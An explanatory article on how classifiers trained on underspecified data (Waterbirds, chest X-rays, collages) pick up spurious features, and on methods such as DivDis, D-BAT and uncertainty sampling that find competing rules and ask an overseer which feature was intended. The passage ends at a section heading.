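# Can People Reliably Tell a Model Which Feature They Mean?

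## Why a model may need to ask which feature is meant

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories using a rule learned from labelled examples. Usually, more than one rule fits the examples. If every photograph labelled "cow" shows grass, a rule about grass fits the labels as well as a rule about cows. One proposed remedy is for the system to find the competing rules and ask a person, called the overseer, which one they meant.

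The usual illustration is a fable in which the US Army trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, using photographs of a forest with and without them. The network did perfectly, even on photographs the researchers had held back, but failed on a new batch. Eventually somebody noticed that the photographs with tanks were all taken on sunny days and those without on cloudy days, so the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

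The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects printed versions going back to 1992, shows that almost every detail changes from one telling to the next, including whose tanks they were, which decade it was, and whether the giveaway was cloud, shadow or a difference in how someone developed the film. The story most likely began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled attending a talk in about the early 1960s and suggesting from the audience that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone ever confirmed this. The company Aligned AI has since re-created the situation on purpose. The essay also argues that the story exaggerates the danger, since modern training routinely varies the brightness of images.

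Still, real cases exist. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe one that Zech and colleagues published in 2018. A network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals had learned to find a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals place it slightly differently, so the token's position helped to predict how common the disease was at each hospital.

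### Waterbirds

Hospital data are messy, and a cleaner case is a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut photographed birds out of their scenes and pasted them onto new ones. Seabirds and waterfowl (gulls, pelicans, mallards) count as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The new backgrounds show ocean or lake, or else bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training images about 95% of the birds of each kind sit on the matching background:

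| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

The label is supposed to depend on the bird, but a rule based only on the scenery mislabels just 240 of the 4,795 images (5%).

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network until it fitted all of these images. Its accuracy on new images averaged 97.3%, with the four groups weighted as in training, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 60.0%. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained the same type of network with and without the 240 mismatched images. Removing those images, so that every training background matched, lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 33.4%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

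### Rules that the data cannot separate

Data are underspecified when several different rules fit them equally well. Each such rule is a hypothesis, and in practice a hypothesis usually takes the form of one trained classifier. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the idea a definition. Let F be all the rules a network could represent, and let L(f) be the risk of rule f, meaning its average loss on examples from the source that supplied the training data. The near-optimal set at level ε is then

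F_ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε }

with ε some small number. Everything in the set performs well on the training source, and on anything else the members may do as they like.

More data can't settle the matter because only inputs on which two rules predict different labels, called disambiguating examples, can provide evidence for one rule over the other. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate. Any two rules from the set then disagree on at most 2ε of the inputs, since at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. In the original Waterbirds data, the bird rule and the background rule predict different labels for roughly one image in twenty. In the version where all backgrounds match, both rules have an error rate of zero, so there are no disambiguating examples.

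Put in terms of probability, for any collection D of matching images,

P(bird rule | D) / P = P(bird rule) / P

because both rules predict the labels in D equally well and that factor cancels. A million further pictures of ducks on lakes leave the odds exactly where they were. Held-out test images have the same defect if they come from the same source, which is why the network in the fable could pass its first test.

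Something other than the data then determines which feature the model learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied image, medical, language and health-record models, training copies of each that differed only in arbitrary settings such as the random seed. The copies scored alike on ordinary held-out data but performed differently on stress tests, which are inputs picked to probe one particular behaviour. Chance isn't the only factor, though. Lee and colleagues point out that standard training tends to settle on the most salient feature, such as a large patch of blue water.

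D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a worse situation. Doctors sometimes use surgical ink to mark skin lesions they judge cancerous, and their judgement may rest on information that the photograph lacks. A classifier that uses the ink will then beat one that looks only at the skin, at least on data from the training source. The overseer wants the rule that looks only at the skin, but that rule has a higher risk, so a system that searches only among near-optimal rules, with ε set very small, may never find it.

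### Spurious for whom?

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. But in Waterbirds the background predicts the label 95 times out of 100. This definition therefore justifies calling the background spurious, and telling the system to drop it, only if someone already has different data in mind or a view about what the label stands for.

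Bell and Wang found the same looseness across 287 papers. Only 12 relied on a causal definition of spuriousness. Many more relied on whether a correlation holds up on unseen data (126 papers), is relevant to the task (104), does harm (80), or is something a human would use (53), and some papers fall into more than one group. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and usually reflects what the developer or user intends. They note that the Waterbirds dataset, for example, assumes that the background is irrelevant.

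That assumption could be reversed. An ecologist who wants to sort photographs by habitat might collect the same matching images with the same labels, 0 and 1. The water would then be the intended feature, the property the overseer wants the model to use, and the bird would be the spurious one, a property that predicts the label in training but isn't what the overseer means. Because the images and labels are the same for either purpose, a person has to tell the model which feature is intended.

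The best recent results on Waterbirds come from people specifying in advance which feature they mean. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, were the first to exceed 90% worst-group accuracy when every training background matched the bird's type. They did this by starting the network's training on outside images of birds pasted onto random backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer used 287 specially annotated images to help separate foreground from background, then shuffled the backgrounds. Both teams decided beforehand which part of the picture to ignore. That is sensible when designers can foresee the problem, and asking the overseer is meant for the cases they don't foresee.

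### Ambiguous inductions

In *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on the online encyclopedia Arbital, the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) used the tank fable to describe what such a system should do. A person who looked at the labelled photographs might notice that the labels could refer to tanks, sunny days, or just bright pictures. That person could ask, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?", and explain the difference in words or with new pictures. Yudkowsky wanted an algorithm that notices when more than one fairly simple concept fits, even if one is much simpler than the rest, and asks the user to choose.

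Computer scientists already had methods for choosing which examples a person should label, but Yudkowsky doubted that they solve this problem. His reason was that brightness is a very simple concept, so the system probably learns it first. It then asks about borderline cases, which for a brightness rule are pictures of middling brightness, perhaps nothing but random pixels. The user, who doesn't know what is going on, correctly labels each of them "not tanks", and the system learns that a tank picture has to be quite sunny. Its questions refine the brightness rule but never test whether the user meant brightness.

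In Waterbirds, the equivalent would be a learner that asks about marshes and riverbanks until it can separate wet scenes from dry ones exactly. Real learners don't always make this mistake. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found that image models with broad earlier training tended to choose the mismatched birds for labelling. Yudkowsky suggested blocking the concept already learned, training again, and seeing whether the model learns a different one. DivDis, a related method from Lee and colleagues, trains several classifiers to disagree.

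One reader objected in a comment on the Arbital page that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say about the two classifications, so the difficulty is motivation rather than inference. The reply was that a system still learning by induction what a "user" is, or wants, can't always rely on that knowledge. The objection is therefore stronger for a system that already has a good model of people than for one that starts from labelled pixels. But even a system with such a model can't distinguish the ecologist from the birdwatcher if both provide the same files.

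*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a formal way for a learner to ask when it is unsure, called "Knows What It Knows" learning. The learner keeps every hypothesis that has done well so far. For each new input, it must either answer, and fail if the answer is off by more than a set tolerance, or pass and see a label. It passes whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree by more than the tolerance. If the labels contain no noise, every pass eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with k hypotheses passes at most k − 1 times. According to the talk, the true rule has to be among the hypotheses from the start, and the guarantee covers only very simple families of rules, which excludes deep networks.

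### What goes into an answer

Which feature a model uses and which feature its overseer means are separate questions that are easy to confuse. An experimenter can find out which feature the model uses by swapping image backgrounds and watching the predictions, without knowing what anyone wanted. But the experimenter can't learn which feature the overseer means by looking inside the network. Even an overseer who fully understands that a classifier relies on water may not have told anyone whether that is acceptable.

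Even when people state the feature they mean, a model may not classify reliably. Roder and Schweighofer instructed Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, to ignore the background in images of birds, and its accuracy on the worst-performing group was 70.6%. Some of its errors may come from trouble identifying bird species rather than from the background, and newer models may do better.

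Suppose now that a system shows the overseer two rows of photographs. The first row holds pictures that the bird rule classes as waterbirds, the second those that the background rule classes as waterbirds. A sound answer takes three steps:

1. Seeing the difference. The overseer has to notice that the rows differ in some systematic way.
2. Tying it to a feature. The second row is full of water, but one could take the common thread to be blueness, or an open horizon.
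3. Judging whether that feature was intended. Someone who never gave the scenery a thought may have no ready answer.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters to test the steps separately. Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time, given that the one before it did. All three then succeed in 0.9³, or about 73%, of cases. If everyone who fails a step guesses between the two rows, half of those guesses are right, and the overall score is about 86%. A study that records only the final choice would report this fairly high score even though more than a quarter of the answers involved a failed step.

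How much of this work the overseer must do depends on the form of the question. A label query asks for the correct label of one example. Tamkin and colleagues describe a classifier trained on red squares and blue circles, where the label of a single blue square shows whether the classifier should use colour or shape. The overseer can label an example, such as a duck in a bamboo forest, without knowing that there are any hypotheses, because the system compares them. In the experiments of Tamkin and colleagues, and in the label queries of Lee and colleagues, the labels came from the dataset instead of a person, so these experiments provide no evidence about the mistakes people make.

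A feature query asks whether a given feature matters for the task. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies the idea to robots that learn from human demonstrations. A person who moves a robot arm without regard to a nearby laptop may not care about the laptop or may have forgotten it, and the movements look the same either way. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives a reason to expect such lapses: it is hard to attend to many objectives at once while teaching. The robot's query names the neglected feature ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop"), and the person then gives more demonstrations with that feature in mind. Naming the feature spares the overseer the first two steps, if the system has a name for it and the overseer understands the name as intended.

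The remaining form is a choice among displayed rules, in which the system shows what each hypothesis relies on and the overseer picks one. The display can be a set of example images, like the two rows above, or a saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that most influenced the model's output. It can also use a concept, which is a property people can name, such as "striped", tied to a direction or unit inside the model. A fourth option is a counterfactual image, a copy of an input altered just enough to change the model's prediction. Lee and colleagues tried saliency maps on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. One classifier's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle, and a single picture was enough to choose between them. But the researchers made the choice themselves, and they had built the task and knew the answer.

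## Training several classifiers that read the same data differently

A system needs at least two candidate rules before it can ask which one the overseer meant. Training the same network several times from different random starting points may not provide them, because the copies tend to learn the same feature. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, tested this on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. In the training collages, any one of the four pictures was enough to predict the label. All 32 networks relied on the digit. On test collages where only the clothing still matched the label, the best of the 32 scored 51.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

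Researchers call this preference for the easiest feature simplicity bias. To counter it, they add a penalty during training that pushes the classifiers apart.

### The DivDis objective

In DivDis, Lee and colleagues train one network with several heads. The shared body turns an image into a list of numbers. Each head is a final layer that turns that list into a prediction, and each represents one hypothesis. Extra heads add few parameters. In one of their small networks, going from two heads to four added 68 parameters to the existing 3,428.

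Training uses a labelled set and an unlabelled one. The unlabelled images, called the target set, come from the setting where people will use the classifier. They have to include some disambiguating examples, such as ducks in a forest, though nobody has to point these out. Training then minimises

Σ_i L_xent(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i L_reg(f_i)

where f_i is head i, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

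L_xent is the cross-entropy on the labelled images, or the average of −log q, where q is the probability the head gives to the correct label. It keeps every head accurate on the training data.

L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target set. It measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's:

L_MI(f_i, f_j) = Σ_{a,b} p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p_i(a) p_j(b)) ]

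Here p(a, b) is the share of target images that head i labels a and head j labels b, p_i(a) is the share that head i labels a, and p_j(b) is the share that head j labels b.

L_reg compares the mix of labels that a head predicts on the target set with a mix p(y) that the designer expects, often the one in the training data:

L_reg(f_i) = Σ_a p_i(a) log [ p_i(a) / p(y = a) ]

A small example shows what the mutual-information penalty does. Take 100 target images and two heads that each label 50 of them "waterbird". The penalty depends on how the two sets of 50 overlap:

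| | Both "waterbird" | Only head 1 | Only head 2 | Both "landbird" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Mostly agreeing | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.19 |
| Always agreeing | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Always opposed | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |

When the heads always agree, two cells hold half the images each. Independent heads would put a quarter in each of those cells, so the penalty is 2 × 0.5 × log(0.5/0.25) = log 2. When the heads always disagree, the other two cells hold half the images each, and the penalty is again log 2.

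DivDis also penalizes two heads that always give opposite labels, because each prediction then reveals the other and both heads may be using the same feature, such as water in the background. It is designed to find a pair in which one head follows the bird and the other follows the background. If the target set contains every combination of bird and background equally often, these two heads agree on half the images, each combination of their predictions accounts for 25 of every 100 images, and the penalty is zero.

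A head could also avoid the mutual information penalty by labelling all 100 images "landbird", because a constant prediction gives no information about the other head's predictions. The third term, L_reg, penalizes this. If the expected mix is half and half, L_reg for that head is log 2. But the published code averages each head's probabilities, so a head that gives both labels a probability of 50% on every target image scores zero on both penalties. A low penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that a head has learned a second feature.

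Lee and colleagues trained two heads on a toy problem. The inputs were points on a square, and the labelled points lay in two opposite quarters, so horizontal and vertical position predicted the label equally well. For about the first 100 steps, both heads learned much the same boundary as in ordinary training. Then the mutual information fell and the boundaries diverged, until one head used horizontal position and the other used vertical. When the researchers trained 20 heads limited to straight boundaries, the boundaries spread over all the directions that fitted the labels.

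### Results on birds, faces and X-rays

The main test used the version of Waterbirds in which every training background matches the bird. The target set was the dataset's validation images without their labels, and some of these show birds on mismatched backgrounds. Lee and colleagues trained two heads, then used 16 labels from the dataset to select one, so no person answered any questions.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
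|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
| Two networks trained separately, better one selected | 36.0% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% |
| DivDis, two heads | 82.4% |

The comparison with separately trained networks is the most informative because the researchers also selected the better of two candidates there. Selection helped little when both candidates relied mostly on the background. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds for Group DRO, a method that gives more weight to the groups on which the network does worst. In this version, however, the training data contain no mismatched birds to give more weight to.

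Results on other data were more mixed. On photographs of faces in which an open mouth always went with lipstick, DivDis raised worst-group accuracy from 57.0% to 85.6%. On a text task, where the model had to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and negation words predicted the answer, DivDis raised it from 22.8% to 71.5%. But when the label was wavy hair and the spurious feature was high cheekbones, DivDis did worse than ordinary training, with 67.1% compared to 71.9%.

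Those correlations were made complete by deleting data.

The chest X-ray test instead used a correlation that arose in real hospitals. Pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining air from the chest through a thin tube. In a public collection of X-rays, many images labelled "pneumothorax" show the tube. A classifier that looks for tubes will miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

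Lee and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased X-ray higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. For diseased X-rays without a tube, AUC rose from 0.717 under ordinary training to 0.737 under DivDis. For those with a tube, it barely changed, from 0.904 to 0.902. Most of the gap between the two groups remained, although untreated cases may also be harder to see. The researchers had sampled the target set so that half of its images showed a tube, which requires knowing which images show one. People had therefore already identified the spurious feature before DivDis produced this small gain.

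### Blocking a feature and training again

Yudkowsky's suggestion of blocking the learned concept and retraining has a close counterpart in a method that needs no target set. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train a first network normally and compute its input gradients, which measure how much the prediction would change if each pixel changed slightly. They then mark the pixels with the largest gradients and train a second network with an added penalty:

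λ Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk )²

A_nd is 1 if pixel d of image n has been marked and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the network's probability for label k. The second network can still use a marked pixel, but training penalizes it for doing so. The marks accumulate over rounds, and the process stops when accuracy falls or the important pixels stop changing.

The method worked as intended on five-by-five images with exactly two valid rules. The first network used the four corner pixels, the second used three pixels in the top row, and the third had low accuracy because no valid rule was left. In a harder test, each handwritten digit came with a grey patch whose shade indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. The first network scored 55% on the test images. One more round raised accuracy to about 96%, matching the same kind of network on digits without patches, but some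 networks in later rounds began using the patches again.

Ross and colleagues intended a domain expert to look through the resulting networks and pick the one with the best reasons, but they didn't test this with any experts. The method marks places in an image, so it is awkward to use when two features share a place, as a digit's colour and shape do.

Teney and colleagues also use input gradients, but train all the classifiers at once and penalise each pair for having similar gradients:

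δ(h) = ∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h)

Here g₁ and g₂ are two classifiers, and h is the representation of a training image that they receive. Both have to fit the labels, so their predictions match at h. If their gradients differ, their predictions separate away from h, so the classifiers will disagree on unfamiliar images even though training never included any.

With this penalty, the collections contained networks that used each of the four pictures in the collage. The benefit was smaller on photographs of people doing six activities, where, for example, climbing was shown on rock in the training photographs and on ice in the test photographs. The best of 64 classifiers improved from 64.9% to 67.1%. Teney and colleagues found the best one by checking the test labels, which a real user wouldn't have. They suggested that somebody who knows the task could choose by looking at pictures of the gradients,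 but they didn't test this.

Lee and colleagues tried this method on the fully matched Waterbirds data and got a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, about the same as for networks trained separately. But they used only two classifiers, and Teney and colleagues had obtained their best results with many more.

### Disagreement on every image

D-BAT, short for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training, is the closest relative of DivDis. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train a first model normally, then a second that must fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled images. For two labels, the penalty on an unlabelled image is

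−log [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign. The penalty is zero when the models confidently give opposite labels. In the example with 100 images, D-BAT therefore prefers the "always opposed" row, to which DivDis gives its maximum penalty.

Both can be right, depending on the unlabelled data. If every unlabelled image shows a mismatch, such as a duck in a forest or a woodpecker on a lake, the bird rule and the background rule disagree on every image. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a result for a simple version of this case. Suppose two features predict the label perfectly in training, the first model uses only one of them, and the unlabelled data contain only the combinations missing from training. The model that minimises the D-BAT objective then uses only the other feature.

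In their experiments on coloured digits, colour predicted the digit in training but was random in testing. Ordinary training reached 12.3% accuracy, and D-BAT reached 90.2%. On the pictures that join a digit to a vehicle, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and other things in place of the vehicles. For tumour detection at a new hospital, it raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 88.8% with images from a different one. These figures are for the better of two models, which the researchers chose by its accuracy on labelled validation data.

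Pagliardini and colleagues also describe how the method can fail. If the unlabelled images look very different from the training images, the second model can learn to tell the two sets apart. It can then use the old feature on images like those in training and give the opposite label on the rest. The two models would disagree where the penalty encourages it, but an overseer could only choose between a model that labels images by water and one that reverses those labels on the unfamiliar images.

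Some later work creates its own images for the heads to disagree on. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a network for satellite and aerial images in which each training image has a 30% chance of being blurred. The heads learn to label the clear images correctly and to disagree on the blurred ones. This is meant to flag unfamiliar images. It probably wouldn't help an overseer choose a feature, because blurring a photo of a duck on a lake leaves both the duck and the lake in the image.

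### How much depends on the unlabelled images

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested DivDis and D-BAT while varying what they call the spurious ratio, the share of unlabelled images on which the spurious rule gives the intended label. A ratio of 0 means that the rule never gives the intended label, and a ratio of 1 means that it always does, as in training.

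On the pictures of digits and vehicles, D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, as their penalties would suggest. Away from its best ratio, a method lost up to 30 percentage points, and adjusting the penalty's strength or the number of classifiers didn't make up the loss. Near a ratio of 1, both methods fell to chance because hardly any disambiguating examples remained.

The effect was milder on photographs of faces, where hair colour was the label and gender the spurious feature. A version of DivDis that trains its classifiers one after another averaged 84.8% accuracy at a ratio of 0, 86.1% at 0.5 and 73.2% at 1. So the exact ratio may matter less on some data, if there are plenty of mismatches. A designer can't easily check this in advance, because calculating the ratio requires the intended labels.

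*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a related limit for methods that compare labelled data from several environments, such as different hospitals. The limit depends on γ, a measure of how differently the environments shift the spurious feature. When γ is zero, the right features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. When γ is above zero and the shifts vary in enough directions, the right features can be recovered. In one setting, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples it. Data from a few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than data from many similar ones.

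### How much depends on the starting network

Designers usually build an image classifier from a pretrained network, one that has already learned from a large image collection such as ImageNet. Benoit and colleagues repeated the fully matched Waterbirds test with ten starting networks, and the table gives worst-group accuracy for six. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are two common network designs, and MoCo-v2 and MAE are ways of pretraining on images without labels.

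| Starting network | Ordinary training | D-BAT, second model | DivDis, better head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labelled ImageNet | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ViT-B/16, labelled ImageNet | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ViT-B/16, no pretraining | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% |

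DivDis got above 50% with only one of the ten, the same pretrained ResNet-50 that Lee and colleagues had used. Even with that model, it reached only 70.5%, compared with the 82.4% Lee and colleagues reported. Benoit and colleagues used a different copy of the dataset and switched off the random image alterations that DivDis normally applies in training, which may explain the difference. Ordinary training also did much better in their experiments, at 30.1% compared with 7.0% in Lee and colleagues' work, so DivDis improved on it by about 40 points rather than 75.

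No starting network was best on every dataset. The ViT-B/16 with labelled pretraining did poorly with DivDis here, but gave the best results for both methods on a dataset of household and office objects. Which network works better also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues constructed an experiment to show this, changing only the unlabelled images. D-BAT's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 55.4% with a simple network and rose from 56.7% to 77.0% with a ResNet-18.

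A head can perform poorly without being random. Benoit and colleagues took heads from a DivDis network without pretraining, used them to label Waterbirds images, and trained two new networks on those labels. The new networks agreed with each other on 91% of further images, compared with 55% when the labels outside the training set were random. The heads had learned regular rules, but the better one had a worst-group accuracy of 28.9%. An overseer shown such heads might see two consistent ways of sorting the images, neither based on the bird.

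### When the intended rule is missing

The same failure occurs on the four-picture collage, where the researchers knew every feature the heads should find. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier for each picture when the other three are random. The last row gives a ceiling for each picture, which Teney and colleagues measured by training a network on data where only that picture predicted the label.

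| | Digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR-10 photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 networks trained separately | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Gradient penalty, 8 networks | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Gradient penalty, 96 networks | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Ceiling | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

DivDis had one head available for each picture, but its best head for the photograph was right only 53.4% of the time, and 52.7% with larger collages. An overseer who meant the photograph could answer every question correctly and still get a classifier barely better than chance. The system would still select a head, because one always scores highest. The overseer would learn that something was wrong only if the system also reported the low winning score or allowed the answer "none of these".

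Adding more heads doesn't reliably solve the problem. Benoit and colleagues gave DivDis two, three, four and five heads on Waterbirds with the MoCo-v2 network, and the best head scored 49.4%, 51.7%, 49.6% and 48.4%, respectively. With the pretrained ResNet-50, performance dropped as they increased the number of heads to 64, apparently because training no longer reduced the penalty properly when the penalty was averaged over so many pairs of heads. The gradient penalty did work better with more networks, as the table shows, but the overseer then has to choose among 96 candidates. Teney and colleagues also warn that training too few networks can leave the intended feature mixed with a spurious one, while training too many can split it into parts.

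There is a mathematical reason why diversity alone isn't enough. Take four unlabelled images, and describe each rule by writing 1 where it gives the intended label and 0 where it doesn't. Consider these seven rules:

0000, 1100, 0011, 1010, 0101, 1001, 0110

Any two of the seven rules agree on at most two of the four images, so the set is diverse, but no rule gets more than two images right. A flexible network can represent all seven while fitting the training labels perfectly. Benoit and colleagues prove the general result that n images allow 2n − 1 such rules. The proof shows only that these useless sets exist, and real networks tend to learn more regular rules. But the proof does mean that something besides the penalty, such as good pretraining, has to steer the heads towards features that people care about.

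For simple models, a system can avoid the problem by listing every good rule. *REALITrees* (2026) does this for decision trees, which classify by asking a series of short questions about the input. It lists every tree with near-best accuracy, instead of training a few varied trees that might not cover the possibilities. It then uses the trees' disagreements to choose which examples a person should label. The list includes the intended rule if that rule is a tree of the permitted kind and is accurate enough.

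Nobody can make such a list for a deep network, and recent attempts to find varied features in larger models have had limited success. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that overcomes simplicity bias on the pictures of digits and vehicles with fewer assumptions about the task than earlier work. The method was ineffective on harder tasks and larger networks, and losses that directly reward diversity didn't appear to help language models. Training on just the difficult examples gave either the same solutions as a random ensemble or new spurious correlations, which suggests that the method still needs a way to pick out structured subsets of the training data.

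## Choosing which examples to ask about

After a system trains several heads, the overseer can identify the one they meant by labelling a few images. The number of labels needed depends largely on which images the system picks.

### Selecting a head with a few labels

In the second stage of DivDis, Lee and colleagues score every image x in the target set by how far apart the heads' predictions are:

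Σ_{i≠j} | f_i(x) − f_j(x) |

Here f_i(x) is the probability that head i gives to a label such as "waterbird". The system ranks the images by this score, gets correct labels for the top m, and keeps the head that is right most often on those m images.

Suppose the bird head gives a duck in a bamboo forest a 95% probability of being a waterbird and the background head gives it 10%, a distance of 0.85. For a duck on a lake, the probabilities might be 98% and 97%, so the distance is 0.01 and the system won't ask about it. Near the top of the ranking, the two heads usually give confident opposite labels, so each correct label matches one head's prediction and contradicts the other's.

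One label would be enough to choose between two heads that followed their features perfectly, but real heads make mistakes. If the better head is right on 80% of the images where the two disagree, a single label identifies it 80% of the time, while a majority of 15 labels identifies it more than 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default and found that this was enough to identify the better of two heads. On the pictures that join a digit to a vehicle, one label was enough.

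The alternative is random querying, which gets labels for a random sample of the target set. Somebody can label the sample before the heads exist, but many of the images in it won't be disambiguating examples. Half the images in the Waterbirds validation set show a mismatch, so a random sample of four contains no mismatches only one time in 16. If 10% of the images were mismatched, a sample of 16 would contain none about 19% of the time, and getting that risk below 10% would take 22 labels.

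Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with two other methods on versions of Waterbirds and a face dataset in which the spurious feature always matches the label. They gave each method between 4 and 128 labelled images from the target set. One of the other methods added mismatched images to the training data and trained as usual. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, trained a network normally and then retrained its last layer on a small set balanced across the groups. DivDis did better with 4 labels than either of them did with 128, and it needed far fewer labels than they did even when the images to label were chosen at random.

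The other methods had to learn a new rule from those labels, while DivDis only had to choose between two rules it had already learned. DivDis had also trained on unlabelled target images, which the other methods didn't use. But the labels can't improve a poor set of heads, such as the ones Benoit and colleagues got without pretraining.

All these labels came from the datasets, so the counts of 1, 4 and 16 assume an overseer who is never wrong.

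### Asking where one model is unsure

Uncertainty sampling is an older method that needs only one classifier. Tamkin and colleagues used a version that scores each unlabelled image by

a(x) = −max_i p(y_i | x)

where p(y_i | x) is the probability the classifier gives to label y_i. The score is highest where the classifier's favourite label has the lowest probability, which with two labels means close to 50%. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained network on a small labelled set, added labels for the highest-scoring images in a larger pool, retrained the network, and repeated the process. Here the labels change the classifier itself, instead of selecting one of several.

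They compared uncertainty sampling with choosing images at random, using four datasets. The last column shows how many times fewer labels uncertainty sampling needed to match random choice's final accuracy.

| Dataset | Task | Gain in accuracy | Reduction in labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | 11 points | 5 times |
| iWildCam | Animal species, at new camera locations | 9 points | 1.8 times |
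| Treeperson | Whether a photograph contains a person | 2 points | 1.6 times |
| Amazon | Star rating of a review, from new reviewers | 1 point | 1.3 times |

Treeperson uses unedited photographs. In its training set, 90% of the photographs with people also contain a building, and 90% of those without people contain a tree.

On Waterbirds, most of the improvement came from the mismatched birds, for which accuracy rose by 25 points on average. Tamkin and colleagues also varied the share of matching backgrounds from 50% to 95%, and the advantage over random choice grew as mismatches became rarer. However, the method can only select examples from the pool, so it wouldn't help if every background there matched.

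The benefit of uncertainty sampling also depended on pretraining. When the same type of network started from random weights, uncertainty sampling did no better than random choice, or did worse. On the wildlife photographs, it beat random choice with two networks of different depths pretrained on the larger image collection, but not with a network pretrained on a smaller one. Even with the pretrained networks, it did no better than random choice, and sometimes worse, on tumour tissue and satellite images, which look very different from the pretraining photographs.

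Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes the relevant features linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers can tell one value of a feature from the other. A simplified classifier shows why this could help. Let b be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let s be +1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose the classifier has learned the score

z = b + 2s

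and gives "waterbird" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A duck on a lake scores 3, so the classifier is 95% confident. A duck in a forest scores −1, which makes the classifier wrong but only 73% confident. Uncertainty sampling would therefore ask about the duck in the forest first.

Now suppose the network has no usable bird feature and the score is just 2s. The network's confidence is 88% for both ducks and drops only when the scenery is unclear. The system then asks about marshes and riverbanks, which is the failure Yudkowsky predicted.

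To test the explanation, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the networks' internal representations to distinguish the four combinations of bird and background. Accuracy averaged 40.2% with pretraining and 31.1% without it, compared with 25% for random guessing. This fits the explanation, but the gap is fairly small, and the experiment didn't isolate separability from the other things that pretraining changes.

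No people answered questions in this work either. Tamkin and colleagues note that the method needs fairly accurate labels, which may require paying experts or trained annotators.

### Asking once, with two pictures

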